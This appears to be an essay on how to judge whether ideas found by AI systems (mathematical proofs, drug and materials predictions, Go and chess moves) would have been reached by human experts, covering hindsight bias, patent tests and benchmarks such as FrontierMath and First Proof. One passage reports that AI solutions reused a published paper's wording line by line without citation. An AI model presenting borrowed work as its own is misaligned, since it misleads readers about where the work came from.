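Neglect alone can delay an idea for decades. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy reported that breathing nitrous oxide relieved pain, and suggested that surgeons might use it. For the next forty years people mostly inhaled it for fun. In December 1844 Horace Wells, a dentist in Connecticut, went to a public demonstration of the gas, where a man hurt his leg and didn't seem to notice. The next day Wells had one of his teeth pulled under nitrous oxide. He needed no knowledge or equipment that Davy had lacked, and patients had good reason to want pain relief.

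Most examples are less clear, because an invention can be feasible long before it is useful. Bernard Sadow patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972, thousands of years after people first used wheels. But earlier travellers often had porters, and wheels work best on the long, smooth floors of modern airports. To show that an invention was neglected, one has to show that nothing else it needed had changed in the meantime. Collections of late inventions also favour ideas that seem simple in hindsight, so they can't show how often neglect causes a delay. Wells's case proves only that a discovery can go unmade for forty-four years without being difficult.

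### Predicting which discoveries people will make

Neglect is easier to measure when researchers know who has worked on what. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) built a model of which discoveries scientists are in a position to make, and tested whether it could predict past discoveries. They defined a discovery as the first report linking a known material to a useful property, such as a drug to a disease it treats.

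Their model represents the literature as a network of materials, properties and authors, in which each paper connects everything it mentions and everyone who wrote it. It then estimates which materials are easy for people interested in a property to think of:

1. Start at a property, such as ferroelectricity (a reversible electric polarisation that is useful in sensors).
2. Pick a random paper that mentions it, and from that paper pick a random author or material.
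3. Pick another paper that contains this author or material, and continue for up to twenty steps.
4. Repeat this 250,000 times, using only papers from the five years before the date of the prediction.
5. Remove the authors from the resulting paths and treat each path as a sentence. A standard language-processing method then places materials and properties that occur in similar paths close together.
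6. Predict that scientists will discover the property in the 50 materials closest to it.

A step through an author represents a scientist remembering her own work or talking to a colleague, and a step through a material represents reading. The random paths will rarely cross between two fields that share no authors and few topics.

Sourati and Evans compared this with a method that Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues had published in 2019, which used only the text of papers. That method trained a program called Word2Vec on materials science abstracts, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numerical representations. It then predicted that the materials whose names were closest to a property's name would have that property. The 2019 study had already shown that some later discoveries could be predicted from text that any scientist could have read. Adding data on who wrote the papers improved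 the predictions considerably.

| Test | Data and date of prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three energy-related properties | 1.5 million papers, about 100,000 compounds, 2001 | Precision about 100% higher than the text-only method, on average |
| Existing drugs for 100 diseases | About 4,000 approved drugs, 2001 | Precision 43% higher than the same model without authors |
| Drugs and vaccines for COVID-19 | About 4,000 approved drugs, start of 2020 | 36–38% of predictions entered clinical trials within a year, against 10% for the text-only method |

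On COVID-19 drugs, the text-only method did little better than chance. About 7% of all the drugs in the pool had entered trials by August 2021, so a random choice would have done nearly as well. The model with authors did far better than chance, but its results are better evidence that it can predict what scientists will study than what they will find. A drug counted as a success whatever its trial found. For the energy-related materials, a discovery was the first paper to mention a material together with words for the property, which doesn't establish that the material has the property.

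The overlap between groups of researchers can help estimate time to discovery. Sourati and Evans measured the overlap between the people who had recently published on a property and those who had published on a material. If 100 people have worked on the property, 50 on the material and 10 on both, the overlap is 10 out of 140, or 7%. Discoveries came sooner where the overlap was larger, for all three energy-related properties, for COVID-19 and for most of the 100 diseases. Their model could also predict who would make the discoveries. Of the 50 authors it ranked highest, about 40% published discoveries of ferroelectric materials or thermoelectric materials (the latter turn heat into electricity) within a year, and 20% published discoveries of solar cell materials.

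### Hypotheses that nobody was likely to reach

Sourati and Evans then reversed the model to look for good ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. They scored each material on how plausible its link to the property was, using the text-only method, and on how many steps through shared authors separated the two in the network. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, determined how to combine the scores. Negative values favoured materials close to what experts had already worked on, zero ignored the distance, and positive values favoured materials far from anything experts had worked on. They called the ideas at the positive end "alien" hypotheses.

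As β rose, scientists later made fewer of the predicted discoveries. For 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19, they also took longer to make the ones they did. During the period studied, nobody tested any of the COVID-19 predictions made with β above 0.4.

To test whether these unstudied ideas were good, Sourati and Evans used scores that don't depend on whether anyone has published on a material. For thermoelectric materials they used a quantity calculated from quantum physics, and for diseases they used how close a drug's targets lie to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. They had such scores for 178 of 404 properties. The average score did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, well after the rate of human discovery had dropped, and for some properties it rose above the average for published discoveries. The best balance between high scores and few human discoveries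 was at a β of about 0.2 to 0.3.

This is good evidence that scientists leave plausible ideas untouched because of who has worked on what. It is weaker evidence that the ideas are right, since the scores are theoretical and nobody tested the materials in the study. Sourati and Evans also say that people would be unlikely to imagine these hypotheses "until the distant future", but their longest test covered eighteen years, and a hypothesis that nobody had studied by 2018 might have appeared in print in 2019.

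The model also rates an idea as easy to reach if the same people know both of its parts, even if those people start from the wrong place. This limitation matters for AI's mathematical results. Every analytic number theorist knows the von Mangoldt identity, and several had worked on primitive sets, so a model like this would probably have predicted an early proof.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, extended the approach from pairs of terms to whole research ideas. They used a language model to break the methods of 16,068 papers on language models into short statements, then grouped the statements into a vocabulary of recurring ideas. One program learned which ideas plausibly go together in a paper, and another learned which combinations are close to what groups of authors have already worked on. They did not use distances in a network of authors, because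 machine learning researchers publish so widely that nearly every pair of ideas was at most two steps apart.

For their test of prediction, they built everything from papers published before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 combinations of three ideas. Papers from 2025 contained 2,424 of these combinations. When ranked by plausibility alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424, or 31%, which is 35.9 times as many as expected by chance. However, 733 of those 762 were among the 1,013 combinations from 2025 that had already appeared in an earlier paper. The top 10,000 included only 29 of the 1,411 that had never appeared before, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to combinations that authors were unlikely to reach raised the 29 to 40, or 3.2 times chance, but lowered the total from 762 to 453.

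Even the better version missed 97% of the new combinations that researchers published within a year. A low score from a model like this is therefore weak evidence that people would not have reached an idea soon. The test also can't assess the ideas that the method was designed to find, because a combination that nobody tries leaves no paper to check against. Artiles and colleagues accept that a proper test would take years. A company that sells research tools funded the work, and two of the authors co-founded that company.

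### Asking the experts

Another approach is to ask people who know a problem how long it would take to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a benchmark called Open Problems, with a pilot set of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians who contributed them guessed how long the person best able to solve each one would have to work full time for a 50% chance of success. Their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. They also estimated how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt at each one, from 2–4 to 50–100.

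This question is better than asking when somebody will solve the problem, because the answer is an amount of effort rather than a date. It deliberately leaves out whether the best person would ever have worked on the problem, so the answer is better evidence of what experts could have done than of what they would have done. The contributors warned that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise".

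In 2019, Will Brian and Paul Larson made a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. They couldn't prove it then or in several later attempts, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian contributed the problem to the FrontierMath benchmark. He estimated that an expert would need one to three months to solve it, that about ten people knew it well, and that five to ten had made a serious attempt, according to an archived copy of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. In 2026, Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro.

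Brian's estimates are consistent only if the attempts were short or the people making them were not the best placed to solve the problem. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of solving it in two months, with the same chance in each month. If five such experts each worked on it for a month, the chance that all of them failed would be about 18%. With ten, it would be about 3%. So either most attempts took much less than a month, or the problem was harder for people than Brian guessed. His comment on the solution slightly supports the second explanation. He had wondered whether the AI's approach might work, but thought it "seemed hard to work out", according to Epoch AI's current page on the problem.

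Gowers also described spending considerable time on two problems before GPT-5.6 Pro solved each at its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Time spent without success gives only a lower limit on how long that expert would have needed, but it is useful evidence because few people record it.

Judgements about a problem can also change once somebody has solved it. Epoch AI removed the hypergraph problem from the benchmark in July 2026, deciding "in hindsight" that it had never been notable enough, though it says the removal had nothing to do with the content of the AI's solution. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old and to have had two independent teams work on it. A conjecture from 2019 would be too recent.

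The guesses are also hard to check. Once GPT-5.4 Pro had solved Brian's problem, nobody could find out whether an expert would have needed two months or twenty years. We can't infer the answer from problems that people still solve without AI, because those are probably easier. People did solve one problem while Epoch AI was preparing the benchmark, but that shows only that some such problems were about to be solved anyway.

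In September 2026 Epoch AI added a separate label to the benchmark for problems that people solved by actively directing an AI. According to its change log, it introduced the label for problems that "would likely not have been solved without AI". The log gives no time period, so the label could mean that experts would have needed another year or that they would never have succeeded.

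## How can the question be tested without hindsight?

People who judge whether experts would have solved a problem without AI usually already know the solution. Epoch AI's staff know it when they label a problem, and the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof had all read the proof. Knowing an answer makes it seem easier to have found, and experiments show that people cannot remove this effect by trying to ignore what they know.

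### What knowing the answer does to a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some students nothing about the outcome and told others that one of the four had happened, varying which one. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In a further experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

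Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which puts a typical person who knows the outcome above about 65% of those who don't. The effect was much larger in an experiment closer to the question about AI. For *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the law professor Gregory Mandel asked mock jurors whether inventions would have been obvious to somebody skilled in the field. Some jurors read only about the problem and the earlier work, while others also read the inventor's solution. In a scenario about teaching people to throw baseball pitches, 24% of the jurors who had not read the solution thought it would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who had. In a scenario about a fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. Instructions that warned jurors against hindsight did not reliably help.

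Mandel's figures show that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right. Jurors who can't think of a solution may conclude that nobody could, so 24% may be too low. To find out which group was closer, somebody would have to give the problem to competent people and see whether they solve it.

### How patent law handles a similar question

Patent examiners have to judge, for every application, whether competent people would have reached an idea that the examiners have already seen. Under US law, an invention does not qualify for a patent if it would have been obvious, before the application, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". This imaginary person has the usual training in the field and knows all the relevant earlier work. In a 1966 case, *In re Winslow*, the judge pictured an inventor in his workshop with every earlier document hanging on the walls. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007),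 the Supreme Court added that the skilled person has ordinary creativity and is "not an automaton".

Examiners at the European Patent Office usually work in three steps:

1. Choose the earlier work that is closest to the invention.
2. State the problem that the invention solves, compared with that earlier work, without including any pointer to the solution.
3. Ask whether the skilled person, starting from the earlier work and facing that problem, would have arrived at the invention.

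In the last step of its test for inventiveness, the European Patent Office considers whether a skilled person would have arrived at the invention, not just whether she could have. Its appeal board drew this distinction in a 1984 case about a tablet with a layer of antacid and a layer of simethicone, a drug that relieves gas. The inventors had put a barrier between the layers. Any competent manufacturer could have added one, but the board asked whether a manufacturer would have done so in the hope of some improvement. Nobody had recognised that the simethicone was moving between the layers, so manufacturers had no reason to add a barrier, and the board allowed the patent.

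The tablet is a clear example of an overlooked idea, yet it still counts as an invention, so a patent is no evidence that an idea was out of reach in practice. The legal test is also weaker because it concerns an ordinary practitioner, while a claim about reach concerns the best people in the field. It sets no period of time, and the examiner applies it after reading the solution. But it is too strict in assuming that the practitioner has read everything, which no real expert has. By the legal standard, Erdős problem 333 was obvious from the day of the 1977 paper that settled it, but Barreto and Price missed that paper.

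Because judges know that hindsight affects them, they also accept evidence from outside the invention itself.

| Sign | What it suggests | Use for an AI's idea |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | People had a reason to solve the problem | Weak, since a problem's age does not show that anybody worked on it |
| Failure of others | Competent people tried and did not succeed | Strong, if records show who tried, for how long and in which direction |
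| Expert scepticism | Experts doubted that the idea would work | Strong, if they said so before they saw it succeed |
| Earlier work that pointed away | The literature discouraged the decisive step | Strong, and the same thing as a dismissed antecedent |
| Simultaneous invention | Others reached the idea unaided, so it took only ordinary skill | Strong if the others are people, weak if they are AI models with similar training text |

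The best of these signs date from before anyone knew the answer. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery activated by adding water. Earlier publications had given reasons to avoid such a design, and military experts had not believed Bert Adams when he said his battery worked, though the army later used it. Erdős repeatedly said he believed the unit distance conjecture, which is similar evidence because it pointed mathematicians away from looking for a counterexample.

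Courts also count commercial success as evidence that an invention was not obvious, but a similar test would not work well for an AI's idea. If experts adopt the idea, that shows it is useful, but a useful idea may have been easy to find.

### Giving the problem to experts without the AI

The most direct experiment is to withhold the AI's idea and see whether experts find it. A company with an unpublished AI solution could keep it secret for three months and pay several teams to work on the problem, with computers and the published literature but no language models. Someone who has not seen the solution should recruit the teams, because the choice of members can reveal which field the answer comes from. The organisers would state the problem neutrally, as "prove or disprove", and follow the European patent rule against pointers to the solution. Referees would decide whether any team had found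 the same idea or another that also solves the problem.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on an AI's idea. It would show whether experts could find the idea within three months if asked to look, but not whether anyone would have asked them. For the unit distance conjecture, the main obstacle may have been that nobody asked.

The organisers would have to decide what equal effort means. GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly needed 80 minutes to prove the conjecture about primitive sets, but if an expert failed to prove it in that time, that would show little. A better match is the effort the field would have spent on the problem over the period in question. If ten specialists would each have spent a month on it in the coming year, the teams should have ten months of work in total.

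A strong claim would also require many teams. If all n teams fail and each had the same chance of success, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Teams that all fail | Highest plausible chance of success per team |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |

The failure of ten teams can't rule out that each had a 26% chance of solving the problem, which would give another ten teams a 95% chance of at least one success. A success is far more informative, because a single team that finds the idea proves that it was within reach. Ten teams of three people, working full time for three months at $100 an hour, would cost about $1.4 million.

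Participants may also guess that the organisers chose the problem because someone has solved it. This is a clue, since a person who believes that a solution exists has a good reason not to give up. In 1939 George Dantzig, then a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late to a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard. He thought they were homework and solved them, then learned that they were famous unsolved problems. Dantzig was exceptionally able, so his story can't show how much the mistake helped him. Organisers could weaken the clue by mixing the problem with four that nobody has solved and telling the teams that they have done this, but the teams would then have to divide their time among five problems.

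### Releasing hints in stages

An experiment with hints can show whether experts reach an idea and how far they were from it. It would be a practical way to measure Gowers's hint length. For the unit distance conjecture, the organisers could prepare a neutral version of the problem and three more that add Gowers's suggested hints one at a time, starting with "look for a counterexample" and ending with a hint about number fields of growing degree.

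The smallest hint that is enough would then suggest the idea's grade. If most teams succeed once they know to look for a counterexample, experts had overlooked the idea. If most still fail after the last hint, the idea was out of reach in practice for at least the time they were given.

It is better to start different teams with different levels of hints than to give every team the neutral version and add a hint each month. The monthly procedure is the simplest, but a team that succeeds in the third month, after two hints, might have succeeded that month with only one. Suppose five teams get the neutral version, five get the advice to find a counterexample, and four of the ten succeed, all of them with the advice. If the advice made no difference, the chance that all four successes would be among the teams given it would be 5/210, or about 2%.

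Teams that receive a true hint also learn that the approach works, so some teams should receive plausible hints about approaches that don't work, and every team should know that some hints are false. The organisers also need far more experts than hints, because an expert who has seen a hint can't forget it and start again.

No one has reported a trial of this kind with experts, but one mathematician has estimated how much a hint would help with a problem he devised. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved, in a 2025 *Annals of Mathematics* paper, that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He then devised a variant of this theorem for maps that may stretch and squash the paper. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), he estimates that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the variant fairly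 quickly, while somebody who did not know it might work for years. The original proof took him about four years, off and on. If his estimate is right, referring someone to that one paper could save them years of work.

### Problems that people have solved but not published

Schwartz wrote the variant for First Proof, the test that draws on mathematicians' own unpublished work. First Proof reverses the experiment, because people already have the solutions and AI systems try to find them. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted a first batch of ten questions, kept the answers encrypted and let anyone try (*First Proof*, 2026). The organisers had no funding or formal grading, and they found some of the submitted proofs nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS). They also could not always tell how much of the work people had done.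 Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought AI had solved six to eight of the ten, Johnson reported in the Washington Post (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026).

The organisers controlled the second batch much more closely. Contributors needed a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online, and they wrote down in advance how new and difficult they thought it was. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several models for up to 30 minutes each, and dropped two for which the models had easily found the answer in the literature. From 28 May to 1 June 2026 they ran four AI systems themselves. Each had one attempt and 24 hours, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions.

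That total combines all four systems. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a program that calls several language models many times, claims the program solved six of the ten problems at about $350 a problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four at about $12 a problem. Seven successes in ten problems are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The contributors' statements make it possible to compare human effort with AI results on the same problems.

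| Problem | Contributors' account of the human work | AI result in the second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | Several days | Solved by ProofCouncil |
| 2, the Möbius band variant | Fairly quick with Schwartz's earlier proof, perhaps years without | Solved by three systems, all of which adapted that proof |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of one person's working time | No substantial progress by any system |
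| 5, random differential equations | Four to five weeks for a team of three | Solved by one system, with a different argument |

Problem 4 took Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four full days, and no system solved it. Problem 5 took three specialists more than a month, and one of them, Jonathan Mattingly, writes that it needed the right mix of people. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but they give reason not to infer from an AI's success how long experts would have taken. The human times are also rough. A referee remarked that an expert who knew two particular lines of research could have solved problem 1 in a few hours.

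People had already solved all ten problems, so the test can show that AI systems reach ideas people have had, sometimes by other routes (as on problems 3, 5 and 9), but not that they reach ideas people would not have had. The systems also had help that the contributors lacked. Everyone involved knew that each problem had a short solution, and the question about the Möbius band included the number √3, so the systems only had to prove that it was correct.

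Withholding a proof does not prevent solutions from drawing on closely related published work. Several solutions to problem 2 reused phrases and labels from Schwartz's published paper, sometimes line by line, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a person who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

The third batch, which the organisers tested in early October, left less room for comparison, as First Proof (2026) reported that at least one system solved each problem. ProofCouncil, which by then used GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. If AI systems can solve nearly all the problems that contributors can pose in this form, the test will need harder problems to separate those that are easy for AI from those that are difficult.

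Old batches also lose their value as tests. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes Ansatz, a system that solved nine of the second batch's problems and part of the tenth with web search switched off. The project used its own grading criterion, and the human solutions have been public since 10 June, so its score isn't comparable with the organisers' results.

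### Models that have read only old text

Another way to withhold an idea is to train a model only on text written before people had it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

If the model succeeded, we would learn that the older literature contained enough for a machine to reach the idea, but nothing new about whether people could, since Einstein did. The test would be more useful for calibrating the model's attempts against human time. Researchers could take a few hundred discoveries that people made after the cutoff, count how many attempts the model needs for each, and check whether those that took people longest also take the model the most attempts. If so, a model from just before an AI's discovery could be used to estimate roughly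 how long people would have taken to make it. The results on First Proof's problems 4 and 5 suggest that the relationship between human time and model attempts may be loose.

Researchers have already done something similar for simple ideas, using the text-only method that Sourati and Evans used for comparison. But that method could only rank known materials and offered no explanations.

Language models are harder to limit by date because they need so much text. A group at the University of Zurich has trained a family of small models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on more than 15 trillion, nearly two hundred times as many. If a model the size of Ranke-4B failed to discover relativity, the most likely explanation would be that the model is weak, and the failure would be little evidence of how hard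 relativity was to find.

A model might succeed because later text leaked into its training data. A scanned book from 1905 can have a preface from 1960, and libraries get some dates wrong. The researcher can also give the idea away in the question. Einstein started from the thought that a person in free fall does not feel her own weight, so asking a model what follows from that already gives it a large part of general relativity.

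Date-limited models have a clear advantage over experts because researchers can restart them and test every hint, including the misleading ones, from the same starting point. They would then learn the smallest hint that a model needs, which is only indirect evidence about what a person needs.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

The number theorist Peter Sarnak would remove even the old text. In his AlphaZero Test, an AI prover with "no access to any outside data or theory" would get the Ramanujan conjecture in its original form and have to decide whether it is true. He named the test after AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from their rules by playing against itself. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), Sarnak described the test in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025 and again in the *Notices* of the American Mathematical Society in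 2026.

The infinite product q(1 − q)^24 (1 − q²)^24 (1 − q³)^24 ⋯ begins q − 24q² + 252q³ when multiplied out, and τ(n) is the coefficient of q^n. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, τ(p) lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limit is about 90.5 and τ is −24. For p = 3 the limit is about 842 and τ is 252. Checking these cases takes only arithmetic, but Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof relies on a large body of theory in algebraic geometry that mathematicians had spent decades building.

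Sarnak expects an AI prover to fail, both here and on most theorems whose current proofs depend on such theories. If he is wrong, he writes, mathematicians could have proofs of statements they care about without understanding why those statements are true. That would be much closer to an idea that humans could not reach even in principle than anything AI has produced so far.

The test is a good way to find out whether an idea came from the AI or from its training text, because a prover trained on no text can't borrow from it. But it can't tell us much about whether experts could have reached the idea, since people proved this conjecture half a century ago. Nobody appears to have run the test. A correct answer of "true" would mean little without a proof, since a guess would be right half the time. It is also unclear what counts as theory, because the prover needs definitions of numbers and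 proofs, and the libraries that contain them reflect many human choices. A failure could mean that theory is indispensable or only that the prover had too little computing time.

Gowers has proposed a different standard, which Gamburd also quotes. He wants AI to prove theorems by methods that are new and surprising but that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". This describes a lot of admired mathematics well, but people can apply it only after they know the method, so they can't use it to judge how hard the method was to find.

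### What a verdict needs on record

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if people see only its successes. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most evidence about what AI can do in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions. Companies and users announce successes and leave out failures. They often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

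These omissions also affect judgements about what experts could have done. If an AI system solved two problems out of a thousand, they were probably among the easiest, and experts who had worked on them might well have solved them too, whereas two solved out of two could be of any difficulty. Researchers can address this by choosing problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does with conjectures from recent papers, or by fixing a list in advance and publishing every result.

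Epoch AI took the second approach with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom selected its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his site, choosing only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He judged their importance before anyone had solved them, so hindsight could not affect his choice. Hindsight may have affected Epoch AI's decision to drop the hypergraph conjecture from its other benchmark.

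Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Epoch AI first ran GPT-6 Astra with about twice the intended budget because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. The team later used its records of each attempt's usage to recalculate the costs, and removed a third solution because it had cost $405.

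The team then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, under looser rules and with larger budgets, and solved three more.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on infinite graphs | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees in graphs | 1 of 3 | $363 |
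| 571, on graphs without a given subgraph | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On 56 of the others, 172 completed attempts produced nothing. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture settled. Someone who heard only about conjecture 571 would think its solution cost $617.

Repeated attempts also give an estimate of the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which no one has for people. GPT-6 Astra settled conjecture 74 every time, by what Bloom thinks are three distinct arguments, so the result was not luck. Bloom and his co-author describe one of these proofs as elementary, though Bloom had picked the problem as one of the hardest and most interesting that remained. An elementary proof is a reason to suspect that experts had overlooked it. But the people who suspect this have already seen the proof, and only experts who haven't could test the suspicion.

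| Missing information | What Epoch AI recorded about the AI | What a verdict would need about experts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The result of every attempt | Everyone who tried, including those who gave up |
| Cost | Money and working time for each attempt | Hours spent, and on which approach |
| Help | No human guidance during an attempt | Every hint, including news that a solution exists |
| Earlier literature | Conjectures open in August 2026, and a library of papers up to 2022 | What each expert had read |

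Hardly anyone keeps the records in the last column. Mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts, and they rarely note how long they spent on them or whether they were trying to prove or disprove the conjecture. If a problem's website asked visitors to log this information while the problem was still open, the log would be free of hindsight and already available when an AI announced a solution.

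## Were the famous ideas of game-playing programs new to experts?

Mathematicians rarely record their failed attempts, but Go and chess players have written down complete games for centuries. Games therefore provide the clearest test of whether an AI's idea was new. A database of past games shows whether anyone had played a move before a program did. Programs stronger than any person can also score the move, so its worth doesn't depend on experts' opinions. Some programs learned only by playing against themselves, so they could not have copied the move from people.

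Within a few dozen moves, most games reach a position that nobody has seen before. Almost every later move is therefore new in a trivial sense, so a useful claim of novelty has to be about a type of move. Game databases contain the moves that people played but not the ones they considered and rejected. A program's score is also only an estimate, except in endgames small enough for a computer to examine every position.

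### Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Its famous move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players knew shoulder hits well but normally made them closer to the edge, as a participant in the forum discussion *What was so great about Move 37* points out. AlphaGo made this one on the fifth line from the edge, which lets the opponent take a wider strip along the side. Some commentators at first thought it was a misclick. Lee took 12 minutes to reply, according to Manning's textbook on programming Go. The professional commentator Michael Redmond said the next day that he still didn't really understand the move.

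Experts' surprise at a program's move is weak evidence that they could not have found it themselves. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the chess computer Deep Blue surprised Garry Kasparov so much in 1997 that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly twenty years. He suspected that a person had helped the computer, which makes sense only if people can play that way.

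*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The figure came from a network that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from an internet Go server where most players were strong amateurs. It therefore estimates how often such a player would choose this move in this position during an ordinary game. A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would play it about thirty times as often, so the network was predicting that people would avoid the move. The figure does not measure whether an expert would have found the move after a week of study, or seen its merit if a colleague had suggested it.

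AlphaGo's search scored each candidate move by adding an estimate of how often it led to a win and a bonus for moves that people were likely to play. The bonus shrank as the search examined the move more often. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that move 37 must have had a very high estimated win rate to overcome the low predicted chance that a person would play it.

Even a move with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played is likely to appear over enough games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* uses a database with 31,559 games between people from 2016 to 2024. If a comparable position came up once in each game, people would have played such a move about three times, though they might not have noticed that it was good.

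KataGo, a later and stronger program, would have exchanged another pair of moves before playing the same move as AlphaGo's move 37, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). On the scale of antecedents, move 37 is a known method that experts had not thought suitable for this kind of position.

### Moves that experts knew and rejected

Around New Year 2017 a stronger version of AlphaGo, called Master, won 60 online games against top professionals. It often invaded a corner early by playing at the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges, underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point. The invader takes the corner, and the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. Players had always used this invasion later in the game, but teachers warned against playing it early because the wall seemed worth more than the corner. Master also left out a customary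 final exchange that strengthens the wall.

DeepMind described a similar trade in another corner line, which most players would not have considered because it gave the opponent a powerful wall. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok soon played it in a tournament game and won. According to *O Meien on AlphaGo*, a discussion of the Taiwanese professional O Meien's analysis, Japanese professionals think programs play such moves to leave the opponent with too many stones in one place. Early 3-3 invasions are now routine in professional games.

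Some rejected moves had a longer history than the professionals who rejected them realised. Chang Hao, a former world champion, said he had been taught to use one AlphaGo move only in handicap games or as an emergency measure. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaGo self-analysis by Fan Hui* found more than 1,000 recorded games with that move. Hashimoto Utaro had introduced it in the 1930s and played it often. The contributor also says that players of the 1930s anticipated many other AI moves, and that AlphaGo's play agrees with the ideas of Takemiya Masaki, a former world champion whom few professionals followed.

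Other moves by Master appear to have been new. In one opening position, professionals had played on the right side of the board in 87% of 354 earlier games, according to the forum thread *A further AlphaGo/Go Seigen parallel* (2017). In four of its 60 games, Master played a move in that position that no professional had tried. If professionals had chosen the move 1% of the time, it would have had a 97% chance of appearing at least once in 354 games.

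The diagonal move of Honinbo Shusaku, the most famous Japanese Go player of the nineteenth century, was a human idea. When White approaches a Black stone in the corner, Black replies one step diagonally, which is solid but slow. In Shusaku's time Black kept the whole advantage of moving first. Later rules gave White extra points to compensate, now usually 6.5 or 7.5, and professionals concluded that the move was too slow. Modern engines rate it as a good reply even with the extra points, and professionals now play it again.

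Shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, has a similar case. Gangi is a defensive formation from the Edo period (1603–1868) that places two silver generals side by side in front of the king's other defenders. Most twentieth-century professionals preferred the Yagura formation. Gangi became popular again around 2017, after strong programs had used it, though the modern version usually places one of the silvers differently.

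In chess, AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, often advanced the pawn in front of its rook early in the game. Opening manuals teach players to bring out their pieces and control the centre first, and advancing this pawn does not help with either. But attacking a castled king with the rook's pawn was already standard. In *My 60 Memorable Games* (1969), Bobby Fischer wrote that he had the technique of forcing open the rook's file "down to a science". AlphaZero often pushed the pawn to the sixth rank and left it there, where it restricted the king for the rest of the game. Leading players, including Magnus Carlsen, are now more willing to advance the pawn early.

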